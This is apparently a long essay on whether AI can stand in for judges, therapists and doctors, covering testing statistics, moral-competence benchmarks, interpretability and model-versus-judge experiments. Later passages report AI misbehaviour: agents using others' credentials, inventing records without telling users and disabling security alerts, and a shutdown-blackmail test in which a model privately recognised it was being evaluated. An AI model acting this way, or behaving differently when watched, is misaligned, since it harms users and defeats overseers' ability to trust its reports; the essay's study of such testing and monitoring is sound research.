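Volokh's reply is easiest to assess in a case where the result is right but nobody can be held accountable for it. Suppose a program rules that a father may see his children only under supervision. Any panel of experts would agree with the ruling, and the reasons in the opinion are the program's real reasons. The father asks who decided. The company that built the program says it never saw his case. The government says it doesn't interfere in individual cases. The retired judges who tested the program read only ten cases, none of them his. On Volokh's view, the father has lost nothing, because accountability exists to prevent bad rulings and this ruling is good.

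The father doesn't know that the ruling is good, and questioning whoever made it would be one way to find out. But this again treats accountability as a means of checking the ruling, and an appeal to an independent panel might work better.

A different example suggests that results are not all that matters. A man owes a shop £50. His neighbour correctly works this out, takes £50 from the man's wallet and gives it to the shop. The shop has received what it was owed, but the man can still complain that the neighbour had no right to decide the matter. This objection wouldn't apply to the program if a legislature had authorised it to decide cases. The father would then have to argue that anyone who uses power over another person should have to answer to that person for it, even when they use it well.

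That principle is plausible, but human courts often fall short of it. Juries are highly role-reversible and are Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's best example of good judgement, but they give no reasons and so are barely accountable. Judges do sign their rulings, though Volokh's impression is that most decline to discuss their reasons afterwards.

Even so, the father learns from a signature that a particular person considered his case and was willing to put their name to the result. A court could offer him this by requiring an official to read and adopt the program's ruling. But if the official signed every ruling without reading it, the father would have the official's name, but no person would have considered his case.

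### Judge.AI

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, the lawyer Jack Kieffaber asks readers to imagine a new democratic country in 2030. Human legislators write its laws, and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe a plan to Judge.AI and find out whether it is legal. If the government later prosecutes them for it, Judge.AI has to give the same answer. Kieffaber stipulates that Judge.AI is perfectly neutral and reads words with perfect accuracy. The country has no lawyers, case law or human judges.

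He aims this at textualists, who believe that judges should apply a statute as written, whatever they think of the outcome. Textualists say that their method makes law more predictable, legitimate and democratic. Kieffaber argues that legitimacy and democracy reduce to predictability, and that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any human court, so a textualist should regard the new country as a utopia. On his account, anyone who refuses must be relying on a moral view about what the law should achieve, which textualists say judges should not do. In his view, people have to choose between formalism, which would welcome Judge.AI, and moralism, which would need a complete account of what is good.

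Judge.AI never misreads a statute and has no biases, so a textualist who refuses it can't be worried about those things. They can still be a textualist, because textualism is a view about how to read statutes, and a person can also have views about who should read them. Similarly, people can want a couple to say their wedding vows exactly as written and still want the couple to be the ones who say them.

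Kieffaber's claim that democracy is valuable only for its predictability is also doubtful. A dictator could publish every law in advance and always follow it. Kieffaber says despots are unpredictable because they can change their minds, but so can voters. He also says the United States could become North Korea in a month if enough people ratified the right amendments. If the dictator and the democracy gave the same notice of any change, they would be equally predictable, and most textualists would surely still prefer the democracy. Kieffaber could rightly call this a moral preference, but a person can be confident that dictatorship is bad without a complete account of the good.

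Kieffaber also quotes Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice most associated with textualism, who said that if he had been a judge in Nazi Germany, charged with sending people to their deaths, he would have had to resign. Kieffaber takes this as a sign that the textualist's job has no moral content, so a machine could do it. But Scalia's remark also shows that a human judge can resign, which Judge.AI can't do. A government that depends on human judges has to find people who are willing to apply its laws. This is a weak protection, since very few German judges refused, but Judge.AI would remove it.

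Some words, such as "cruel" and "reasonable", have no precise meaning for Judge.AI to find. Kieffaber says it could flip a coin in such cases, as long as it told people the answer in advance and didn't change it. But in an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner said he wants a person to flip the coin in close cases "so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

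Kieffaber's coin would be fine for choosing which side of the road to drive on, where people mainly need to know the answer. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a punishment is cruel, because knowing the answer in advance does little for the prisoner. People can argue about a machine's decision too, and a language model will argue back, so Posner's remark is not quite right if he meant it literally. It makes more sense as a remark about who should have the power to make law. When a statute doesn't settle a case, whoever decides it is partly making the law, and people in a democracy usually want to be able to question and replace whoever does that.

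Kieffaber answers that citizens who dislike one of Judge.AI's readings can ask the legislature to reword the statute. That would give them some control, but only after the decision, and legislatures don't have time to reconsider every close case. He also accepts that whoever builds and maintains Judge.AI could gain a dangerous amount of power, and proposes new checks and balances to restrain "ambitious IT departments". If those checks worked, the case for a human judge would be fairly strong where the law doesn't settle the case, but much weaker where the statute is clear.

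### Judges, therapists, radiologists and translators

The view that it matters who decides is most convincing when a judge sentences a defendant. The judge has power over someone who didn't choose to be there, the sentence expresses blame, and several sentences might be defensible. But the same judge also sets hearing dates, and few defendants would mind if a program did that.

A therapist usually has no such power over clients, who can leave, but the relationship can be part of what clients came for. Someone who talks about a childhood they have never mentioned to anyone may want another person to know about it. Volokh quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said in 1975 that no computer program was adequate for psychiatric use, but that the same was true of some human psychotherapists. Sagan's point is a good defence of using a machine for a client who wants exercises for insomnia, but not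 for one who wants to be known by another person. Since clients can choose, this wish is a reason to tell them when they are talking to a machine and to keep human therapists available, but not much of a reason to stop other people from using the machine.

The view has much less force for a radiologist, whom the patient may never meet. The patient wants to know whether the shadow on the scan is a tumour, and a biopsy can often settle that. The patient may well want to hear bad news from a person, but their own doctor can tell them. The patient with back pain is in a similar position, at least if they only want to know whether to have a scan. Both patients would still want the hospital to answer for any mistakes.

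Volokh begins his argument with court interpreters because translation might seem to be the easiest case. An interpreter only conveys what the witness said and doesn't decide anything about the witness. But witnesses depend heavily on interpreters because they can't check the translation. An interpreter who secretly sided with the police could ruin a witness's case by changing a few words. The people who control translation software might have loyalties, but the software has none of its own. That is an advantage for the witness, who can rely on the software without the risk that it will betray them.

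## Whether an imitation holds up in cases it was not tested on

A witness who relies on translation software needs it to translate her testimony correctly, but nobody has tested it on that testimony. Patients and litigants are in the same position. A test shows how a machine handled past cases, but how it handles a new one depends on the process that produced its answers. That is a practical reason to care about what happens inside the machine, and it applies even to Volokh, who would have experts audit an AI judge's code.

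### What a clean record shows

Suppose a clinic tries a machine on 300 patients with back pain, picked at random, and it advises all of them correctly. That doesn't mean the machine never fails. If it fails on a proportion *p* of such patients, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that *n* tests turn up no failures is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For *n* tests without a failure, statisticians usually put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* at about 3/*n*. If *p* were higher than that, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean tests, the machine could still be failing one patient in a hundred. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 clean tests.

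The tests also have to be independent. If the clinic produced its 300 cases by rewording ten real ones, it may have learned little more than it would have from ten tests, and ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

Suppose the clinic is choosing between two machines. One advises against a scan only after checking for signs of nerve damage, while the other relies mostly on age. They disagree only about young patients with nerve damage, such as the forty-year-old with the numb groin, who make up 1% of the clinic's patients. The chance that a test of 100 patients includes none of them, so that the two machines give identical answers throughout, is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

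Suppose the clinic picks the second machine, which is right about everyone except these patients, and a hospital then installs it in an emergency department where they make up 20% of the total. The machine made 10 mistakes in every 1,000 patients at the clinic, and now it makes 200, all of them about people who needed urgent treatment. The first machine is as accurate as it was at the clinic.

The 3/*n* rule does not help here, because it applies only to cases like those in the test. Researchers call a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use a distribution shift. A larger test at the clinic would help only if somebody checked which patients the machine got wrong. Among 1,000 clinic patients, about ten would have this problem, and the second machine would get them wrong and still score 99%.

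Cases can also change because people adapt to the machine. If litigants discovered that a certain phrase tends to win, as Volokh feared they might, a flaw that affected one brief in a thousand during testing could affect most briefs a year later.

### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) apply this worry to moral questions in a *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to give morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to give those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Similarly, the clinic's two machines perform equally well on most patients, but only the first is competent.

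The paper gives three reasons to care about competence: it helps people predict what a model will do, it helps the public decide how far to trust the model, and it bears on whether to describe the model in moral terms at all. Someone who holds the outcome view can ignore the third reason but not the first. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, the authors think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. One of their examples is a model that decides who gets an organ transplant.

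Competence is hard to establish because a model may reason about a moral question or only reproduce what such reasoning looks like, and its answer can read the same either way. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Language models have learned from a huge number of moral arguments, so a thoughtful answer to a well-known dilemma is weak evidence that the model reasoned about it. People often rate models' moral advice highly, but those ratings don't measure how the model produced the advice.

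Memorised test items are one version of this problem. Researchers publish their questions, the questions end up in training data, and a later model may recall the answers. If 180 of the clinic's 300 test cases had been in the training data, only the other 120 would be much evidence of how the model would perform on new patients, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 2.5%. The clinic often wouldn't know which cases to discard.

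Another sign of an imitation is that its answers change with the format of the question. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT, a research lab that studies AI and moral philosophy, describes a 2024 experiment with 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The best models showed strong preferences, such as for truth over loyalty, but gave the same answer only 60–80% of the time when the researchers put the same dilemma in a different form. These were older models, and people's answers also vary with wording. Still, a tenant could reasonably object to a ruling that depended on whether the clerk had listed the landlord first.

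### A father who is also a half-brother

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, designed to expose a facsimile, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. A good adversarial test uses a case that few people have written about and that misleadingly resembles a familiar one. Their example is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son then raises the child as its father but is also its genetic half-brother.

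Suppose a man donates sperm so that his son and the son's partner can have a child. A model that goes by resemblance may reject this as incest, because it involves conception within a family and tangled relationships. But the donor and the child's mother are not blood relatives and need not have had sex, so the usual reasons for objecting to incest don't apply. A competent model's answer would cover other concerns, such as whether the son or his partner felt pressured and what the family will tell the child.

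One good answer would not prove much, since a model might just have learned to approve of sperm donation. A tester could then make the donor the *mother's* father. The story changes by about one word, but the child's genetic parents are now a father and his daughter, so the objection about inbreeding fully applies. A model that gets both versions right has probably worked out who is related to whom. The tester needs a new pair once this one is published, because later models may have seen it in training.

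The *Nature* paper also identifies two difficulties that would remain even if models had not memorised any answers. First, moral decisions depend on many considerations, moral and otherwise, whose relevance varies with context, so a tester who changes a detail needs to know whether the answer *ought* to change. Second, people around the world disagree about morality, so a model that they all use can't be marked against one society's answers. Both difficulties make it harder to write the answer key, and a poor answer key can make a competent model look as if it is only imitating moral judgement.

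### Prepared and unprepared cases

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of moral tests for AI models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that the tests mainly check whether models match human verdicts on carefully prepared cases, which may not be the ability an adviser needs in the real world. People who ask for advice rarely present a prepared dilemma. They are more likely to send a long message about a difficult week at work and mention halfway through that a colleague has been signing for safety checks nobody did.

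In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues measured how much the preparation helps. They divided moral competence into five abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, judging how important each one is, saying why it matters, reaching a coherent verdict, and recognising when more information is needed. They then compared six leading models with professional philosophers and with people without special training.

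In the first experiment, which used the standard kind of short ethical story, the models generally did better than the untrained people. According to MINT, GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of the five abilities. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that scattered the relevant features among irrelevant details and used no morally loaded words to point them out. Several of the models did significantly worse than people on these scenarios, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for noticing the relevant features fell sharply.

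The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so it is poor evidence about what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. Its finding about testing is less dated. The person who writes "a doctor must choose between keeping a patient's secret and protecting the patient's wife" has already picked out the two facts that matter, but the model gets credit for finding them. Medical tests have the same weakness when they give the model a case summary that a clinician wrote.

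Lazar, who worked on both of those papers, has since argued that some sceptics went too far. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote marking schemes. Each scheme lists 10 to 30 things a good analysis should do. When models wrote open-ended analyses, even the best met only about 60–75% of these criteria.

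Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because nobody writing an ordinary answer mentions every relevant consideration. They therefore asked the models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, schemes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed. Across 11 models, there were 5,748 considerations that only a model listed and 2,542 that only a philosopher listed, even though the researchers had picked these dilemmas to favour the philosophers.

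A low score on MoReBench doesn't prove bad reasoning, because some of the lost marks came from flaws in the test. About 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

However, the results for small models suggest that the new task is rather easy. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, only a few percentage points less than the leading models. Its open-ended answers scored 54.4%, while the leading models scored about 70%. If a very small model can list so many of the considerations a philosopher would, then listing them can't be most of what good moral judgement involves. Zhu and Lazar partly accept this. They describe writing a marking scheme as a sign of what a model knows, and organising that knowledge into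 a sound answer as a different task.

The MoReBench results also do little to challenge the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, because every MoReBench case is already written up as a dilemma. The models could identify which considerations bear on a moral problem once somebody had pointed out that there was one. The results don't show whether the newest models would notice the colleague who signs for safety checks, but this would be fairly easy to test.

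### Tests designed for people

A driving examiner watches a candidate for about forty minutes and never checks whether the candidate would recognise a pedestrian in a costume, because anyone who can drive through a town can do that too. An examiner of self-driving cars can't assume that a car has this ability just because it can drive through a town.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a general account of why the assumption fails for machines. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are many kinds of goal and environment, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, they don't think all intelligent beings fit on a single scale with people somewhere in the middle. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, outwardly in what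 it does or inwardly in how it does it. They call AI "strange" because it can be far better than people at one task and then make an error few people would make at the next, sometimes within the same subject.

Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody should conclude from this that they have the broad abilities of a person with the same score. At best, doing well on such puzzles goes along with certain other abilities in humans. The same caution applies to a machine that passes a medical licensing exam, since the exam does not test whether a candidate can tell that a patient is frightened.

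Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply their argument to sceptics as well. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make an image-recognition program mislabel it completely. Critics took this as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were, but a 2019 experiment found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes would seem just as ridiculous to a being that didn't make them.

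This is a good reason not to call a machine stupid because of one bizarre error. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to rely on the machine, because a clever system with unknown blind spots can do more harm than a mediocre one with well-known weaknesses. Doctors' typical mistakes have been studied for generations, and hospitals have routines for catching them. A hospital would have to discover a machine's typical mistakes from scratch, and tests designed around human weaknesses may miss them.

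### Whether looking inside can replace testing

When a machine's outputs don't reveal how it produces them, researchers can try to examine the process directly, which is called interpretability. In the case of the clinic's two machines, this might show that the second one responds to the patient's age and hardly at all to numbness, without waiting for a patient on whom the two machines disagree.

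The most ambitious version of this idea, a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, has not worked out so far. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that it has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and seven colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

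Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are increasingly needed because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

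Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its first part turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in English. Its second part tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both parts together to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals, reasoning that a description that allows an accurate reconstruction must have captured much of what was there.

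These descriptions have revealed things that the model's writing left out. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons. It didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but its translated activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test. In most of those 10, the model hardly ever mentioned this in its written reasoning.

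The facsimile problem also applies to the tool that produces these descriptions. Training rewards its first part for descriptions that help the second part rebuild some numbers, and a description could do that while including plausible but wrong details. Researchers therefore have to check the descriptions against something else, usually the model's behaviour. That check matters because the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help predict behaviour.

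Some researchers are more hopeful about reading networks piece by piece. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 artificial neurons. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. He gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to two seemingly unrelated things, foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointy objects.

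Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron can do one thing alone and another in combination with others. This is the main reason why looking inside a model can't yet replace testing. Researchers can show that a good process is present much more easily than they can rule out a bad one. If they find the part of a medical model that checks for nerve damage, for example, they still don't know whether another part overrides it in some cases, such as when the patient writes in slang.

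Inspection can make testing far more efficient, though. If researchers found signs that a machine relied heavily on age, the clinic could skip the random sample and test the machine on 20 young patients with nerve damage. A machine that misjudges half of such patients has only about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. The inspection wouldn't have to be very reliable, because a false alarm would lead to only 20 extra tests.

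### Better tests or a more human-like machine

Someone who holds the outcome view can accept all of this and reply that it calls for better tests, not for machines that think like people. The clinic could have rejected the second machine by trying it on enough patients with numb groins, without knowing how it worked. The sperm-donor case and the cluttered scenarios are also tests, and whoever marks them reads only the answers.

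This seems right as an answer to people who demand human-likeness. Competence, as Haas and colleagues define it, requires that the relevant considerations produce the answer, but it doesn't require human feelings or even human steps. A machine that detected nerve damage from a pattern in patients' typing that no doctor has noticed would be competent if the pattern tracked nerve damage in every setting where people used the machine. A human-like process doesn't guarantee competence either, as the shoppers who chose stockings by their position showed.

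It is harder to accept that tests alone could be enough. Nobody can test every case, except with something like Block's imaginary machine, whose makers have already gone through every possible conversation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model cannot be tested in every environment it might meet, and treats how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover security alerts and switched them off. A sensible employee would have known what the user meant, and it is easy to see why nobody had written a test for this misunderstanding.

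OpenAI's remedies roughly fit the outcome view. Besides running fixed sets of test cases, the company monitors how models behave in real work and uses AI agents as auditors that keep changing a situation until the model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to these auditors because they don't sample at random, and an afternoon's search can find a fault that would affect one user in a million. But a search that finds nothing can't be converted into a failure rate, because the fault may be absent or the auditors may have looked in the wrong places.

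The arithmetic also assumes that a machine treats a test case as it would treat a real one, and a model that recognises the test may not. This can make the model look worse as well as better. OpenAI found in one study that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were worth running, but their scores were not estimates of real failure rates. Making tests more realistic helps until models get better at spotting them. To find out whether a model has noticed a test, a tester has to look at its reasoning or internal activity, so even a test of outcomes can depend on evidence about the process.

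Human-likeness can also be useful as evidence, though it isn't required. If a hospital knew that a machine reached its verdicts much as doctors do, it could use what people have learned about doctors, including where they go wrong, and a fairly short examination might be enough. If the machine worked very differently, the hospital would first have to find out what to test.

That is a drawback, but it may be well worth accepting. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they had seen its effects in a great many patients. But aspirin stayed the same, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be sufficient for the next. A hospital that relied on its record with the old model would have to build up much of that record again with the new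 one.

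## How today's systems match and depart from expert judgement

Most experiments comparing machines directly with experts used models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to the best systems at the end of 2026. The experiments are still useful for studying who is right when the machine and the expert disagree, a question that better models won't settle.

### The war-crimes appeal

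The best-known comparison in law reuses an experiment on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a real war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported or went against the lower court's decision, and whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide one of the four resulting versions.

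The earlier ruling, or precedent, had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, though law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. There were only about eight judges per version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The defendant's character seems to have mattered a good deal, although it had no bearing on the legal issue. The rates at which the judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants.

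In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, the opposite of what the judges did. Students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Legal scholars call this approach formalist because it applies the stated legal rule and ignores everything else, including sympathy.

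Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges had. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of their work that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, describes asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to take sympathy into account. Neither approach worked. Even when the model acknowledged that a defendant was sympathetic, it dismissed this as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture.

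That explanation is hard to reconcile with a larger experiment. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six sets of short cases, about 50,000 decisions in all. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, but disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just. A system with formalism built into its architecture could hardly have made that switch. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, also made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained far more rigid than people.

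These models failed to balance law and justice. Suppose the law gives tenants ten days to appeal against an eviction, and a tenant who spent a week of that time in hospital appeals on the eleventh day. Most people would think the deadline and the hospital stay both matter, and would want to know whether the delay had harmed the landlord. A model that either enforces the deadline or excuses the tenant, depending on its instructions, isn't weighing these considerations, so it isn't exercising judgement. This is a more serious failing than formalism, because whoever writes the instructions has more or less decided the case.

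Newer models may balance considerations better, and even older ones were sometimes swayed by influences outside the law. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o and two other models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases.

### The choice-of-law problem

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a drier problem, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim about a car accident. Both people involved lived in one state and had crashed in another, so the judges first had to choose which state's law applied.

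Courts in Wyoming apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. Courts in South Dakota apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a looser kind of test that lawyers call a standard. Klerman and Spamann assumed that in this case it pointed to the state where both people lived, which gives these correct answers:

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both people from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both people from Kansas |
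|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

The judges followed the law in 52% of their rulings and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 100%, according to *AI jako soudce*, a Czech Computertrends article that quotes the paper. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each.

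The judges' 52% score counts any departure from the law as Klerman and Spamann read it as an error, although a standard leaves judges some freedom to reach a different answer. The score therefore doesn't mean that they got nearly half their cases wrong in every sense. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper, reports that judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. In two of the Wyoming versions, every judge followed the rule. Wyoming's rule was both clear and based on the place of the accident, so the experiment can't show whether its clarity made judges more likely to follow it or whether they simply preferred the law of that place.

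Some evidence supports the preference. Klerman and Spamann, in a summary of the experiment posted by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, say that judges who should have applied the looser standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. A judge who always chose that law would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, and would score 50%, the same as a judge who tossed a coin would score on average.

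GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout also scored 50%, so by this measure they were the best imitations of a federal judge in the study. But a matching score isn't enough to make them good imitations, because two judges who each depart from the law half the time may never do so in the same case. A machine that imitated judges would have to depart from the law in the same cases they do.

GPT-4.1's low score also makes it less clear what the test measures. The slightly older GPT-4o had followed precedent closely in the war-crimes appeal, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI's models had since become more merciful. Perhaps GPT-4.1 just couldn't work out which law applied. To score 100%, a model must be willing to follow the rule and also able to see what the rule requires, and the newer models are more able. (They may also have read about the experiment in their training data, since Klerman and Spamann circulated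 it in 2021, but GPT-4.1 could have read about it too.)

### The official story of judging

It seems odd that a system trained on so much legal writing should decide so differently from the people who wrote much of it. Posner's explanation, as reported by the University of Chicago Law School, is that models learn the "official story" of law from the formal reasoning in published opinions and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions. The French account adds that textbooks describe an idealised legal system in which judges follow the law and never make it, and that developers may have trained the models to respect the rule of law.

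The war-crimes experiment directly supports this explanation. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who read only those reasons would conclude that precedent decides appeals and that the defendant's characteristics make no difference. GPT-4o decided as if it had drawn that conclusion, so it may have imitated the reasoning judges write down quite faithfully, but not the way they actually decide.

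This can't be the whole explanation, because opinions also record who won and describe the parties. A model trained on enough of them could learn that sympathetic parties win more often than the stated rules would predict. Katz and Zamir's models had probably learned something like this, since they became a little less formalist when prompted to predict judges' decisions. But judges choose which facts to put in an opinion, and a judge swayed by something irrelevant has a reason to leave it out.

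The gap between the reasons and the decisions also weakens Volokh's blind test. A panel of retired judges that read GPT-4o's opinion in the war-crimes case would find the usual discussion of precedent. The panel would not notice that the defendant's character had not affected the decision, because the human judges' opinions don't mention his character either. A machine could therefore win the test even if few of the panel would have decided the cases the same way.

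### Copying the judges or following the law

A perfect imitation of these judges would let a defendant's character influence an appeal about an unrelated issue, and would depart from the law in almost half of the accident cases. A machine that always follows the law would imitate them less well, so a court that wants an AI judge has to choose between imitating human judges and always following the law. Posner and Saran conclude in their January 2025 draft that the choice may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have not settled in centuries.

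Posner and Saran lean towards the judges' approach. They argue that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad decision is a strength, though it can look like a weakness. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students. Posner asked the audience at his lecture whether they would want law students to be judges.

The comparison with students is weak evidence. Learner drivers may keep to the speed limit more strictly than experienced ones, but that doesn't make speeding part of driving well. Students lack much of what judges have, such as practice at telling when a witness is lying, so they could be worse judges overall and still be right about precedent.

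The argument about bad rules is better, but it depends on whether judges depart from the rules in the right cases. Suppose following a rule gives a just result in 80 of 100 cases and an unjust one in the other 20. A machine that always follows the rule gets 80 just results. Judges who depart from it in 16 of the 20 bad cases, and mistakenly in 6 of the other 80, get 90. Judges who depart from it in only 8 of the bad cases, and in 14 of the others, get 74, which is fewer than the machine. Both groups depart from the rule 22 times, so how often judges depart from it doesn't show whether they are wiser than the machine.

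The two experiments offer only hints about which group real judges resemble. The more sympathetic party did no better in the accident case, so sympathy doesn't explain the judges' departures there. But the judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs, and Klerman and Spamann (2021), in an earlier version of their paper, report that many awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to cap it. Some may have thought the cap unjust, while others may have made a mistake, since the University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture mentions occasional factual and legal errors.

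In the war-crimes case, the judges' silence about the defendant makes the influence look more like bias than wisdom. If the defendant's character had been a good reason to uphold or reverse the decision, a judge could have said so and let a higher court disagree. The conventions of legal writing may discourage such frankness, but a litigant can't challenge a reason that nobody writes down, even if it is a wise one.

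A developer can take a middle course between copying everything that judges do and enforcing every rule to the letter. Judges could review cases where their colleagues departed from the law, with no deadline, and say which departures they would defend in public. A machine trained on those answers would learn the standard that judges aim at, including its exceptions, and fewer of their slips. It would still learn any mistakes that judges defend after thinking them over.

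### Sentences and the average judge

Sentencing is different because the law usually allows a range of sentences rather than one correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark for accuracy.

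A machine that imitates the average expert judgement may give an answer that few experts would give. If five judges would sentence the same man to two, four, six, eight and ten years, the average is six. A machine that always gives six is closer to the average than four of the five judges, even though only one of them would have chosen that sentence. This may be an improvement, because averaging cancels out individual judges' unusual harshness or leniency, and the man's sentence no longer depends on which judge he gets. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share.

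The consistency may also disappear when a court changes its AI supplier. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney made it 24.4 percentage points more likely to favour breaking a contract, while the same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less likely to. GPT-5 was already at the maximum and didn't change. A client with a difficult contract might therefore get opposite advice from two models, even though each would give the same answer if asked again.

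### Rating the news by different cues

In law, the machines that disagreed with the experts at least followed a recognisable rule. Machines can also agree with experts for reasons that have little to do with the experts' standard. Loru, Nudo and colleagues looked for this in ratings of news outlets in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). Their group includes Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the "fault lines" paper.

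Researchers gave six models, the newest from 2025, the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess sites on criteria such as factual accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. Depending on the model, the answers matched NewsGuard's ratings for 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable.

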